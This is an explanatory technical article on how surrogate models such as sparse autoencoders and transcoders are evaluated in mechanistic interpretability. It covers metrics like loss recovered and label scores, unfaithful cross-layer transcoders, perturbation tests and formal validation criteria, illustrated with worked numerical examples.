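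| Automated label scores | Predictions made from a feature's label with the feature's activations | Validation of the label, not of the surrogate | Whether the feature matches anything the network uses |
| Sparse probing | Predictions made from a few features with people's classifications of the texts | Validation, for detecting known concepts | Whether the network uses those concepts |
| Steering | The network's output before and after someone adds a feature's direction | Validation, for controlling the output | Whether the network normally uses that direction |
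| Ablation in the original network | The output before and after someone removes a feature's contribution | Validation of a causal claim, if the surrogate predicted the effect | Other inputs, and backup mechanisms |
| Perturbation tests of a whole replacement model | The effects of the same change in the replacement model and in the original network | Validation of the mechanism | Changes and inputs that nobody tested |

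The verification rows contain only weak evidence. Stronger checks, such as unit tests and artificial data with a known dictionary, test the training program rather than a particular surrogate of a real network.

Papers report the average number of active features mainly so that readers can compare reconstruction at equal sparsity. The number is hardly a test in itself. In a TopK autoencoder the developer sets it, so measuring it only confirms that the program followed the setting. In an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, training determines the number, but there is no correct value to compare it with.

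### How 95% explained variance can miss a behaviour

Explained variance on held-out data validates a surrogate for copying activations accurately on average, and few people want a surrogate for that alone.

Suppose an activation vector has 20 independent entries with equal variance. A surrogate copies 19 of them perfectly and always returns the average value for the last one, so its explained variance is 19/20, or 95%. Suppose also that the later layers make the network refuse a request exactly when the last entry is above its average. With the surrogate spliced in, the network would never refuse, and someone who studied only the surrogate would not find out what refusals depend on. A surrogate that copied only the last entry would have an explained variance of 5% and would preserve every refusal.

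The example can be more extreme if the entries vary by different amounts. Let $v_i$ be the variance of entry $i$, and suppose that some output is a sum of the entries with weights $w_i$. Then

$$\text{loss of explained variance from omitting entry } i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

$$\text{its share of the variation in the output} = \frac{w_i^2 v_i}{\sum_j w_j^2 v_j}$$

Suppose one entry has 0.1% of the variance and a weight of 100, while all the others have a weight of 1. Omitting that entry lowers explained variance by only 0.001, but it accounts for about 91% of the variation in the output.

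### Loss recovered

Splicing the surrogate into the network takes account of what the later layers do with the activations. Researchers measure the next-token loss with the surrogate in place. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. They then compare the result with the original loss and with the loss after some much cruder replacement, usually setting the activations to zero:

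$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{surrogate}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0 and the loss with the surrogate is 3.3. Then

$$\frac{12.0 - 3.3}{12.0 - 3.0} = \frac{8.7}{9.0} \approx 0.97$$

At a score of 97%, the loss has still risen by 0.3. Since $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$, the probability of the correct next token has typically fallen by about 26%, for example from 50% to about 37%.

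The score looks so good because the baseline is so bad. This is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{surrogate}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The surrogate affects only the numerator, so a worse baseline always gives a higher score. Zeros can be a very bad baseline because the later layers may never have received anything like them in training. If researchers instead replace each activation vector with the average one and the loss is 6.0, the same surrogate recovers 90%. With a baseline loss of 4.0, it would recover 70%. Scores from different layers or networks are therefore hard to compare unless researchers also report the increase in loss itself.

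Descriptions of the score can also mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the increase in loss with the surrogate divided by the increase with zeros. In the example, that would be 0.3/9.0, or about 3%, which is the share of the loss *not* recovered.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, so it can hide large errors on a few of them. Suppose a surrogate raises the loss by 3 on one token in a hundred and leaves the others unchanged. The average rises by 0.03, so the surrogate recovers 99.7% in the same example, even though the probability of the correct token typically falls by 95% on the affected tokens. The surrogate that removed all refusals might also get an excellent score if harmful requests were rare in the test text. Someone using a surrogate to study refusals should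 measure the loss, or better the refusals themselves, on requests that the original network refuses.

### What a label score tests

An explanation such as "the network recognised an idiom" holds only if the label "idioms" describes when a feature is active and the feature represents something in the network. Automated label scores test only the first condition.

The procedure starts with texts that strongly activate the feature. A pipeline built by the research group EleutherAI marks the activating words in each text and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. In one set of examples, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which a model could reasonably describe as "idioms".

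A language model, the judge, then receives the label and some new texts. In the detection test, it decides which texts contain words that activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, every text has some words marked, and the judge decides whether those are the words that activate the feature. Both tests take less compute than OpenAI's original method, which predicts the strength of each activation. Researchers often report the result as the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

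This procedure uses the network's activations, but its result doesn't depend on what the network does with them. Suppose a surrogate is given an extra feature that is active on the word "Tuesday" and has a decoder column of zeros. The label "the word Tuesday" would get a perfect score, even though the feature would contribute nothing to the surrogate's copy and the network might not treat Tuesdays differently from any other day.

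### Good label scores for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether label scores can at least distinguish a trained network from a random one. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with its original starting weights, before any training
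- a randomised model, with each weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a similar randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control, consisting of the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and also judged them, mainly by fuzzing.

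The control's labels scored close to chance. The scores for the untrained and randomised models were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's, and for Pythia 6.9B the curves overlapped. Explained variance showed broadly the same pattern. Loss recovered has no useful meaning for a random network, which predicts text very badly with or without a surrogate.

Heap and colleagues also published details of individual features, including two randomly sampled from each of eight layers of Pythia 6.9B. The figures below are averages of these features' scores. Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activations spread over different tokens, and is zero if the feature responds to a single token.

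| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Label score, layers 0–12 | Label score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Starting weights | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Over all 16 features, the average label score is 0.85 for the trained model and 0.84 for the untrained one. Each figure in the table is based on only eight features, so the differences in label scores may be due to chance. The difference in token entropy in the later layers is much larger and agrees with what Heap and colleagues found in their full samples. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few.

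In layer 28 of the untrained model, one feature responds to the token "old", and its label scored 0.97. In the same layer of the trained model, the five published examples for one feature all mention the company Procter & Gamble. Its label describes it as fragments of words and scored 0.71. The trained model's feature is probably more interesting, but it was harder to label.

A high score doesn't always mean the label is right. In a randomised model, one feature is active on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". Its label, which is about polite expressions of gratitude, still scored 0.95. The judge may have ignored the label and relied on the same letters being marked in many of the examples.

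It may seem odd that a random network has readable features at all. But a random network still gives every token its own vector, which is the same each time the token appears, and later layers do not necessarily destroy this information. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ lists how strongly each is present and $\epsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

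$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so it is just as sparse. Nonlinear functions complicate this. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random MLPs seemed to make some inputs sparser, but the researchers left open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparsity or add to it.

### Defences of sparse autoencoders

Several people defended sparse autoencoders in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of these results. One argued that label scores were similar because single-token features are the easiest to label, and pointed out that all the sampled features from the random networks were single-token features. Another blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that features from random networks were much worse than those from real ones. One participant had found a feature that tracked a token's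 position in the text and did not expect to find one in a random transformer.

The discussion also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-token features and others it could not interpret, and concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that label scores separated trained from random networks in that work, and they found a clearer gap in their own smallest models than in their larger ones.

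These arguments are a convincing defence of sparse autoencoders, but not of the average label score. They are largely consistent with the position of Heap and colleagues, who do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. If single-token features are enough to produce a good average, then a good average is weak evidence that a surrogate has found anything the network learned in training. Token entropy helps identify such features, but Heap and colleagues call that analysis preliminary and do not regard it as a direct measure of how abstract a feature is.

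The surrogates of the random networks in this experiment may still be valid. A random network carries information about which token it received, so a feature for "old" may represent that network correctly. But the label score is not evidence of learned computation. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomized parts of the *surrogate*, which tests whether a surrogate needs learned features to score well.

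### What changes when someone shuffles the decoder

*SAEBench* (2025) combines many of these practices into one set of measures. Besides reconstruction and other core scores, it includes sparse probing, label scores, a test for feature absorption, a test of whether features can help a model "unlearn" something, and three tests that involve changing or removing features:

- RAVEL is an editing test of the kind that Korznikov and colleagues used, in which only one fact should change.
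- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example texts in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the features most associated with gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation trains one classifier for each of several professions. It removes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that classifier suffers more than the others.

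Chanin's experiment shows which parts of an autoencoder these scores depend on. He shuffled the decoder of a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature was active on the same texts as before but contributed another feature's direction. He also made an autoencoder with random weights and the same average number of active features.

| Score | Original | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
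|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Label score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling leaves the surrogate unable to reproduce the network's activations, but it barely changes the sparse probing or label scores, because both use only the feature activations. These scores can therefore support a claim about when a feature is active, but not about what it contributes to the network. The scores for random weights are also well above zero, so someone who didn't know this baseline might mistake 0.744 for evidence of a mediocre but meaningful surrogate.

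Sparse probing has another limitation. It trains a simple classifier on a few features and compares the classifier's answers with human labels for the texts, not with anything the network does. Suppose a language model's activations reveal whether a text comes from a British newspaper, but no later layer uses this information. A feature could still detect British newspaper texts perfectly. Probing would validate it as a detector of those texts, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses this information to make its predictions.

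Probing works fairly well for that narrower use. On artificial data with a known dictionary, Chanin found that autoencoders whose directions better matched the true ones usually had higher probing scores. The rank correlation was 0.55 to 0.82 on tasks that combined concepts inside and outside the autoencoder's expected range. On easy tasks, however, the scores were too similar to distinguish between autoencoders. When probes for single concepts could use 16 features, almost every trained autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy, although the average match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

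The scores that depend on the decoder are not necessarily better. When Chanin removed 500 features, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell as training went on. He also built a perfect autoencoder for the artificial data from the true directions and activations. With the usual setting of ten removed features, it did worse on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin advises against using either score. RAVEL's main score varied little when he repeated it, but he could not check it against a known dictionary because it needs a real language model. *SAEBench*'s scores for when features are active are therefore better tested than its scores for what features do.

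### Steering and ablation

Steering and ablation both change the original network directly. If $d_i$ is the decoder column of feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its activation, the two changes are

$$\text{steering: } x \to x + \alpha\, d_i \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x \to x - z_i(x)\, d_i$$

where the researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$.

Steering tests whether a direction is useful for controlling the output. Conmy and Nanda found a single feature for anger in GPT-2 XL that improved on an existing direction for making the model's text angrier, but their results for a direction about weddings were more mixed. Even a clear success would not show that the feature is active when the network processes an angry text, because the formula for steering does not include $z_i(x)$. A feature with a useless encoder row and a good decoder column would steer just as well. Success also would not show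 that the network normally uses the direction, since a large enough push may produce activations that never occur otherwise. Adding random directions of the same length as a control shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the push.

Ablation comes closer to testing what the network normally does, since it removes only as much of the direction as the feature contributed on that input. But the direction may overlap with others. If $d_i$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with another concept's direction, removing 4 units of it also changes the reading of the other concept by 2, and the output may change because of that second concept. Ablation can also understate the feature's effect, because another part of the network may compensate for the removal.

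An ablation can validate a surrogate only if its result is compared with the surrogate's prediction. Suppose the surrogate predicts that removing a feature will lower the probability of an answer by 12 percentage points, but removing it from the original network lowers the probability by 3. The surrogate's prediction is wrong by 9 points. Without that prediction, the 3-point fall would still be a finding about the network, but it would not show whether the surrogate was accurate.

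Comparing an autoencoder with a supervised dictionary, built using knowledge of the relevant concepts, helps estimate how large an effect a good feature could have. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes making this comparison on specific tasks. For example, if removing the supervised direction lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%, and removing the autoencoder's feature lowers it only to 80%, the feature has a quarter of the supervised direction's effect (10 percentage points rather than 40). The supervised dictionary is itself a surrogate, so it provides a practical standard rather than the true answer.

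Perturbation tests of a replacement model apply the same idea to many features at once. Researchers make the same change in the replacement model and the original network, then compare the effects on later activations and the output. This is the most direct test of mechanistic faithfulness in the table, because two models that agree on ordinary inputs may still respond differently when someone changes an intermediate step.

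## Can a surrogate match the network's outputs and compute them differently?

Different sorting algorithms sort a list into the same order by different steps, so the sorted list doesn't show which algorithm produced it. Olah (2025) uses this comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to explain that a surrogate may describe steps the network does not take, even if the training code is correct and the outputs agree on every tested input.

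A surrogate is mechanistically faithful to a network if it computes its outputs through the same steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness with perturbation tests. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the related demand that an explanation of a network should be causal and falsifiable.

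### A lookup table in place of two steps

The simplest example comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers chose a small network's weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which is +1 for true or −1 for false, and it computes

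$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. In the opposite case $f$ is 1, and if $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The sum $e + f$ is therefore 1 exactly when $a$ XOR $b$ is true, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 only if both sums are 1:

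$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs, supplying $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ through one set of decoder columns and $i$ through another. Four of them recognised the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four each detected that one of the XORs was false. The surrogate was a lookup table that went from the inputs to the answer in one step.

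An intervention shows the difference. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the network has $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. Setting $e$ to 0 before the second layer reads it makes $i$ fall to 0. The surrogate predicts that $i$ will stay at 1, because the features that supply $i$ read only $a$ to $d$. Training the surrogate longer would not fix this error, since its reconstruction is already perfect.

The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders, whose features can write only to their own layer. These reproduced the outputs equally well, and their second-layer features read $e$ to $h$, as the network's second layer does.

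### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

A simplified lookup table shows why the loss favours this solution. The feature

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

is 1 for the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and 0 for the other 15. Changing the signs gives a similar feature for any other input. Four inputs need no feature, because both XORs are false and all five neurons are 0. The remaining 12 inputs need one feature each, so on average 0.75 features are active. If the features copied the neurons instead, an average of 1 would be active in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, or 1.25 in total. Both solutions reconstruct the network perfectly, but the lookup table is sparser.

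A penalty that also counts the size of the decoder columns does not remove the advantage. Anthropic's penalty for a feature with activation $z$ is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(\kappa\, \|w\|\, z\big)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are constants and $w$ is a single long vector made by joining the feature's decoder columns for all the layers it writes to. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, $w$ has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features would have a total length of $N$. The function tanh makes extra layers even cheaper because it levels off at 1. With $\kappa = z = 1$ and leaving out $\lambda$, a feature that writes to one layer costs 0.76, and writing to a second layer adds only 0.13. A new feature in the second layer would add another 0.76.

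The researchers suggest adding up the lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to $N$ layers would be penalized as much as $N$ features, but they had not tested this. In an online discussion of the work, someone who had tried it on Qwen 3 models reported that it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

### Signs of the shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the researchers looked for side effects of the shortcut. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer, even though the researchers trained them jointly to make the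 comparison fair.

They then compared published transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences. For each prompt, they calculated how much of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from each layer's features. In the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

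Both results fit the theory, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder might show the same pattern. If a concept persists through ten layers, the surrogate is supposed to represent it once, with an early feature that writes to all ten. The researchers acknowledge that such a feature can look identical to a shortcut. The two Gemma surrogates also came from different developers, so they probably differed in more than the number of layers a feature could write to.

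A case study of Gemma gives more direct evidence. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence, the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, the researchers found features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and in none of 20 control texts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

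The researchers could not find a counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder's circuit. That circuit suggested that the network had simply memorised the licence, whereas the per-layer circuit suggested that it combined general knowledge of grammar with a few memorised corrections. The researchers concede that the cross-layer account might be correct. The steering results make this less likely, because they show that directions representing verb form affect the network's prediction. However, they do not establish how much the network normally relies on those directions.

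Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar discrepancy. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen activating a feature for Denmark, and the two then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the exchange also happens in the network, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

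### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

In the online discussion, one commenter asked for inputs on which the Boolean surrogate and the network give different outputs, such as numbers other than +1 and −1. The commenter thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can give the same outputs on new inputs and still compute them differently. For example, repeated addition and the method taught in school both multiply whole numbers correctly.

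The simplified lookup table supports the reply. The sum of its four features for true answers is

$$i_{\text{table}} = \sum \text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big)$$

where the sum covers the four combinations of signs. If all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, both this sum and the network's $i$ are equal to $\text{ReLU}(|a-b| + |c-d| - 3)$. No test of the final answer in that range, even with fractions, can reveal that the table skips a step. Comparing intermediate values can. For the input $(1, -1, 0.5, -1)$, both give $i = 0.5$, but the network has $e = 1$ where the table predicts 0.5.

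Another commenter thought a single layer of features could represent this function faithfully, and asked whether it mattered which circuit one observed. The researcher answered that the network has two steps and the surrogate is meant to reveal them. The same commenter objected that the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researcher agreed that it had missed a feature, but argued that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic. A single example cannot establish that the omissions are systematic. The GPT-2 comparison is better evidence, though it is indirect.

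### A memorising feature that the network lacks

Olah's example has only one layer, so skipped steps cannot be the cause. The target network computes the absolute value of each entry of its input with two neurons:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder finds the same solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now had a new feature that recognised $p$ and produced all three of its nonzero entries at once:

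$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\alpha\, p \cdot x - \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. The network treats $p$ like any other input, so this feature describes something that is not there. It lowers the loss because the correct solution needs three active features for $p$, while the memorising feature needs only one. Olah found that such features appear when there is both enough repetition in the training data and enough pressure towards sparsity.

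The feature can give the right output for $p$ and still respond wrongly to a small change in the input. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, it returns $p$, the correct output. If the first input rises by 0.1, the network's first output rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same, but the feature's three outputs all rise by 0.1.

The Jacobian records these responses. It is a table with one row for each output and one column for each input, and every entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that input. For the first three entries at $p$, the two Jacobians are

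$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the loss. In this example that sum is 6, from the six entries off the diagonal. Computing the full tables would be very expensive for a large network, but a random vector $v$ gives a cheap estimate. If its entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

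$$\|J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{surrogate}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{network}} v - J_{\text{surrogate}} v\|_2^2$$

In Olah's experiment, this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three entries were still slightly off.

The method has two weaknesses. A surrogate can match the Jacobian by using barely active features with large weights, which contribute little to the penalty or the output. Olah also expects superposition to blur a real network's Jacobian. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large component for the concept and nine small ones that an explanation should ignore, so a surrogate should not aim for a perfect match. Olah calls the note very preliminary.

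### Modelling representation and modelling computation

Olah thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder models a representation, so if its features are readable and add up to the activations, they legitimately describe what the activations contain, even if they are inconvenient for studying the next step. A transcoder models a computation, so it can have readable features and a small error and still be wrong about how the network gets from input to output. The transcoder and the network may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

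Replacing a network one layer at a time limits how far a surrogate's computation can diverge from the network's. Each transcoder has to predict the network's state after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm.

The Boolean example shows how a cross-layer transcoder avoids this limit. The transcoder matched the network's state after both layers without having to compute the second state from the first. The memorising feature shows that a surrogate's computation can diverge somewhat from the network's even within a single step.

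### Why an exact match can be worthless

Circuit tracing depends on cross-layer transcoders, so Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs in several ways. In the first test, the full replacement model with 10 million features predicted the same most likely token as their 18-layer network on about 50% of the test prompts.

They took these prompts from short passages of public text and kept only tokens that the network predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removed easy tokens, so the result does not estimate agreement on ordinary text. The test is also demanding because errors accumulate from layer to layer, giving later features distorted inputs unlike those the surrogate saw in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that the network was small, the texts were short and similar to the training data, and other measures of agreement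 might show a different pattern.

A small reconstruction error does not guarantee similar outputs either. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that when a "bridging loss" was removed from training, the reconstruction error stayed very low but the outputs differed more from the original network's, especially when transcoders replaced the final layers.

Other replacement models agree with their networks much more often, and some researchers have drawn conclusions about mechanism from this. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for the smallest network had the same top token as the network 98.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that surrogate quality could not explain their failure to find a certain kind of circuit. In *DifFRACT* (2026), researchers replaced all 32 MLPs they were studying in an image generator with transcoders.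 The generator still produced qualitatively the same images, so they judged the transcoders faithful enough for circuit analysis. Neither conclusion follows from the agreement alone, because the Boolean surrogate agreed with its network on 100% of inputs and still missed a step.

Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model for individual prompts. It matches the network exactly because it adds the surrogate's errors back as constants. It also keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors from the original run.

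Adding the errors back makes the outputs match the network's exactly for any surrogate, so the match is not evidence of validity. If every feature were always zero, the outputs would still match, but the attribution graph would contain only tokens, outputs and error nodes, which represent the errors added back as constants. An error node affects later nodes but has no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace the computation back past it.

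The importance of error nodes varies between prompts and surrogates. For the text "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the predicted word "telephone" could be traced back to the input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error nodes. When a prompt disguised a request for malware with misspellings and odd capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

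### What perturbation tests add

The added constants do not help the surrogate predict the effect of a change. Suppose someone adds $\delta$ to the input $x$ of an MLP. The constant is still $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, where TC is the surrogate's output, so it cancels when the researcher compares the results before and after the change:

$$\text{predicted change} = \text{TC}(x + \delta) - \text{TC}(x)$$

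$$\text{actual change} = \text{MLP}(x + \delta) - \text{MLP}(x)$$

These can differ, so a perturbation test can fail. For very small changes it amounts to comparing Jacobians.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about circuit tracing. An explanation based on a replacement model is first an explanation of that model, and matching outputs only tests behaviour. But when researchers replace Texas features with California features in the original network, it answers "Sacramento". If the surrogate had misrepresented the computation, its predictions about such interventions would tend to fail.

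Ameisen and colleagues also tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph suggested that one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into paths, but not this explanation of the exact answers.

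For a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features in the original network. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values, so halving every measured effect would not change it. It also ignores whether an effect was positive or negative here, because they used absolute values.

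Some of the agreement is almost automatic. Suppose feature A writes directly to the stream that feature B reads. With attention patterns fixed, removing A changes B's pre-nonlinearity value by an amount that depends on the same activation and weights as the graph's edge from A to B. The experiment will nearly always confirm that edge, even if the network uses neither feature. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free". If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C and C promoting a word, the real test is whether C and the word respond to a change in A.

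They also compared the local replacement model with the network as a whole. After changing a feature, they recorded how all the activations shifted in each model. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the shifts are equally long, these figures mean the same thing:

$$\frac{\|u - v\|^2}{\|u\|^2} = 2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

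The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the predicted sizes became much less accurate than the predicted directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the local model does not recalculate the scaling factors. They kept attention patterns fixed in both models, so these tests don't show whether the surrogate can predict changes in attention.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better and matched the network's top token more often, but in the perturbation tests they were slightly worse at predicting directions and much worse at predicting sizes. Someone who chose the dictionary that best matched the network on ordinary inputs would therefore have chosen one that was worse at predicting the effects of interventions.

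Many of the case studies succeeded despite these discrepancies, but their tests were coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, looked at the direction of the effect, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level. The perturbation results support detailed predictions for a few layers at most. Barez and colleagues still list as an open question whether any evaluation can reliably detect unfaithful explanations from cross-layer transcoders.

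### Formal criteria for the intermediate steps

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose criteria that test each step of an explanation. They treat the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. For each step, the researcher supplies one function that translates activations into readable symbols and another that translates the symbols back.

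| Criterion | Procedure | What should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the explanation from the start up to step $k$ | Its symbols and the network's translated state after step $k$ |
| Component equivalence | Give step $k$ of the explanation the network's actual state before that step | Its symbols and the network's translated state after step $k$ |
| Prefix replaceability | Replace the network's first $k$ steps with those of the explanation | The final output and the original output |
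| Component replaceability | Replace only step $k$ | The final output and the original output |

Each agreement must hold for at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of inputs. Researchers estimate $\epsilon$ by counting failures on test inputs and calculating an upper confidence limit. For example, Palumbo and colleagues found no failures of one criterion in 80,000 tests, which gives a 95% limit of about 0.00004 for $\epsilon$.

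Testing each step separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of 10 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on as many as 50%. With 20 steps, it could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the criteria to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables, so there were only 32 ways to assign truth values. The first layer gathered the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer responded to formulas that particular assignments would make true. Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. The simple description lists assignments for each neuron, which is active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, in which an assignment can also reduce a neuron's activity.

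| Upper limit on the error rate | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| State of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description predicted the network's answer more accurately than the other description did, but it predicted the neurons less accurately. A researcher who compared only outputs would have chosen the description that was less accurate about the intermediate step. Replacing the neurons with each description and checking the network's final answer would have led to the same choice, since the error rates were again 0.29% for the simple description and 1.28% for the other. According to Palumbo and colleagues, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, two established methods for testing explanations, tend to compare only outputs and not internal states.

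The results also depend on the translation functions. When Palumbo and colleagues turned symbols back into activations, they had to give active neurons higher values than their own threshold required. Without this adjustment, replacing the neurons changed the final answer on up to 13.5% of inputs for the simple description and 24.9% for the decision trees.

A similar problem arose with an earlier explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when two intermediate states counted as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. But one step failed completely when the states' values had to match after rounding to one decimal place.

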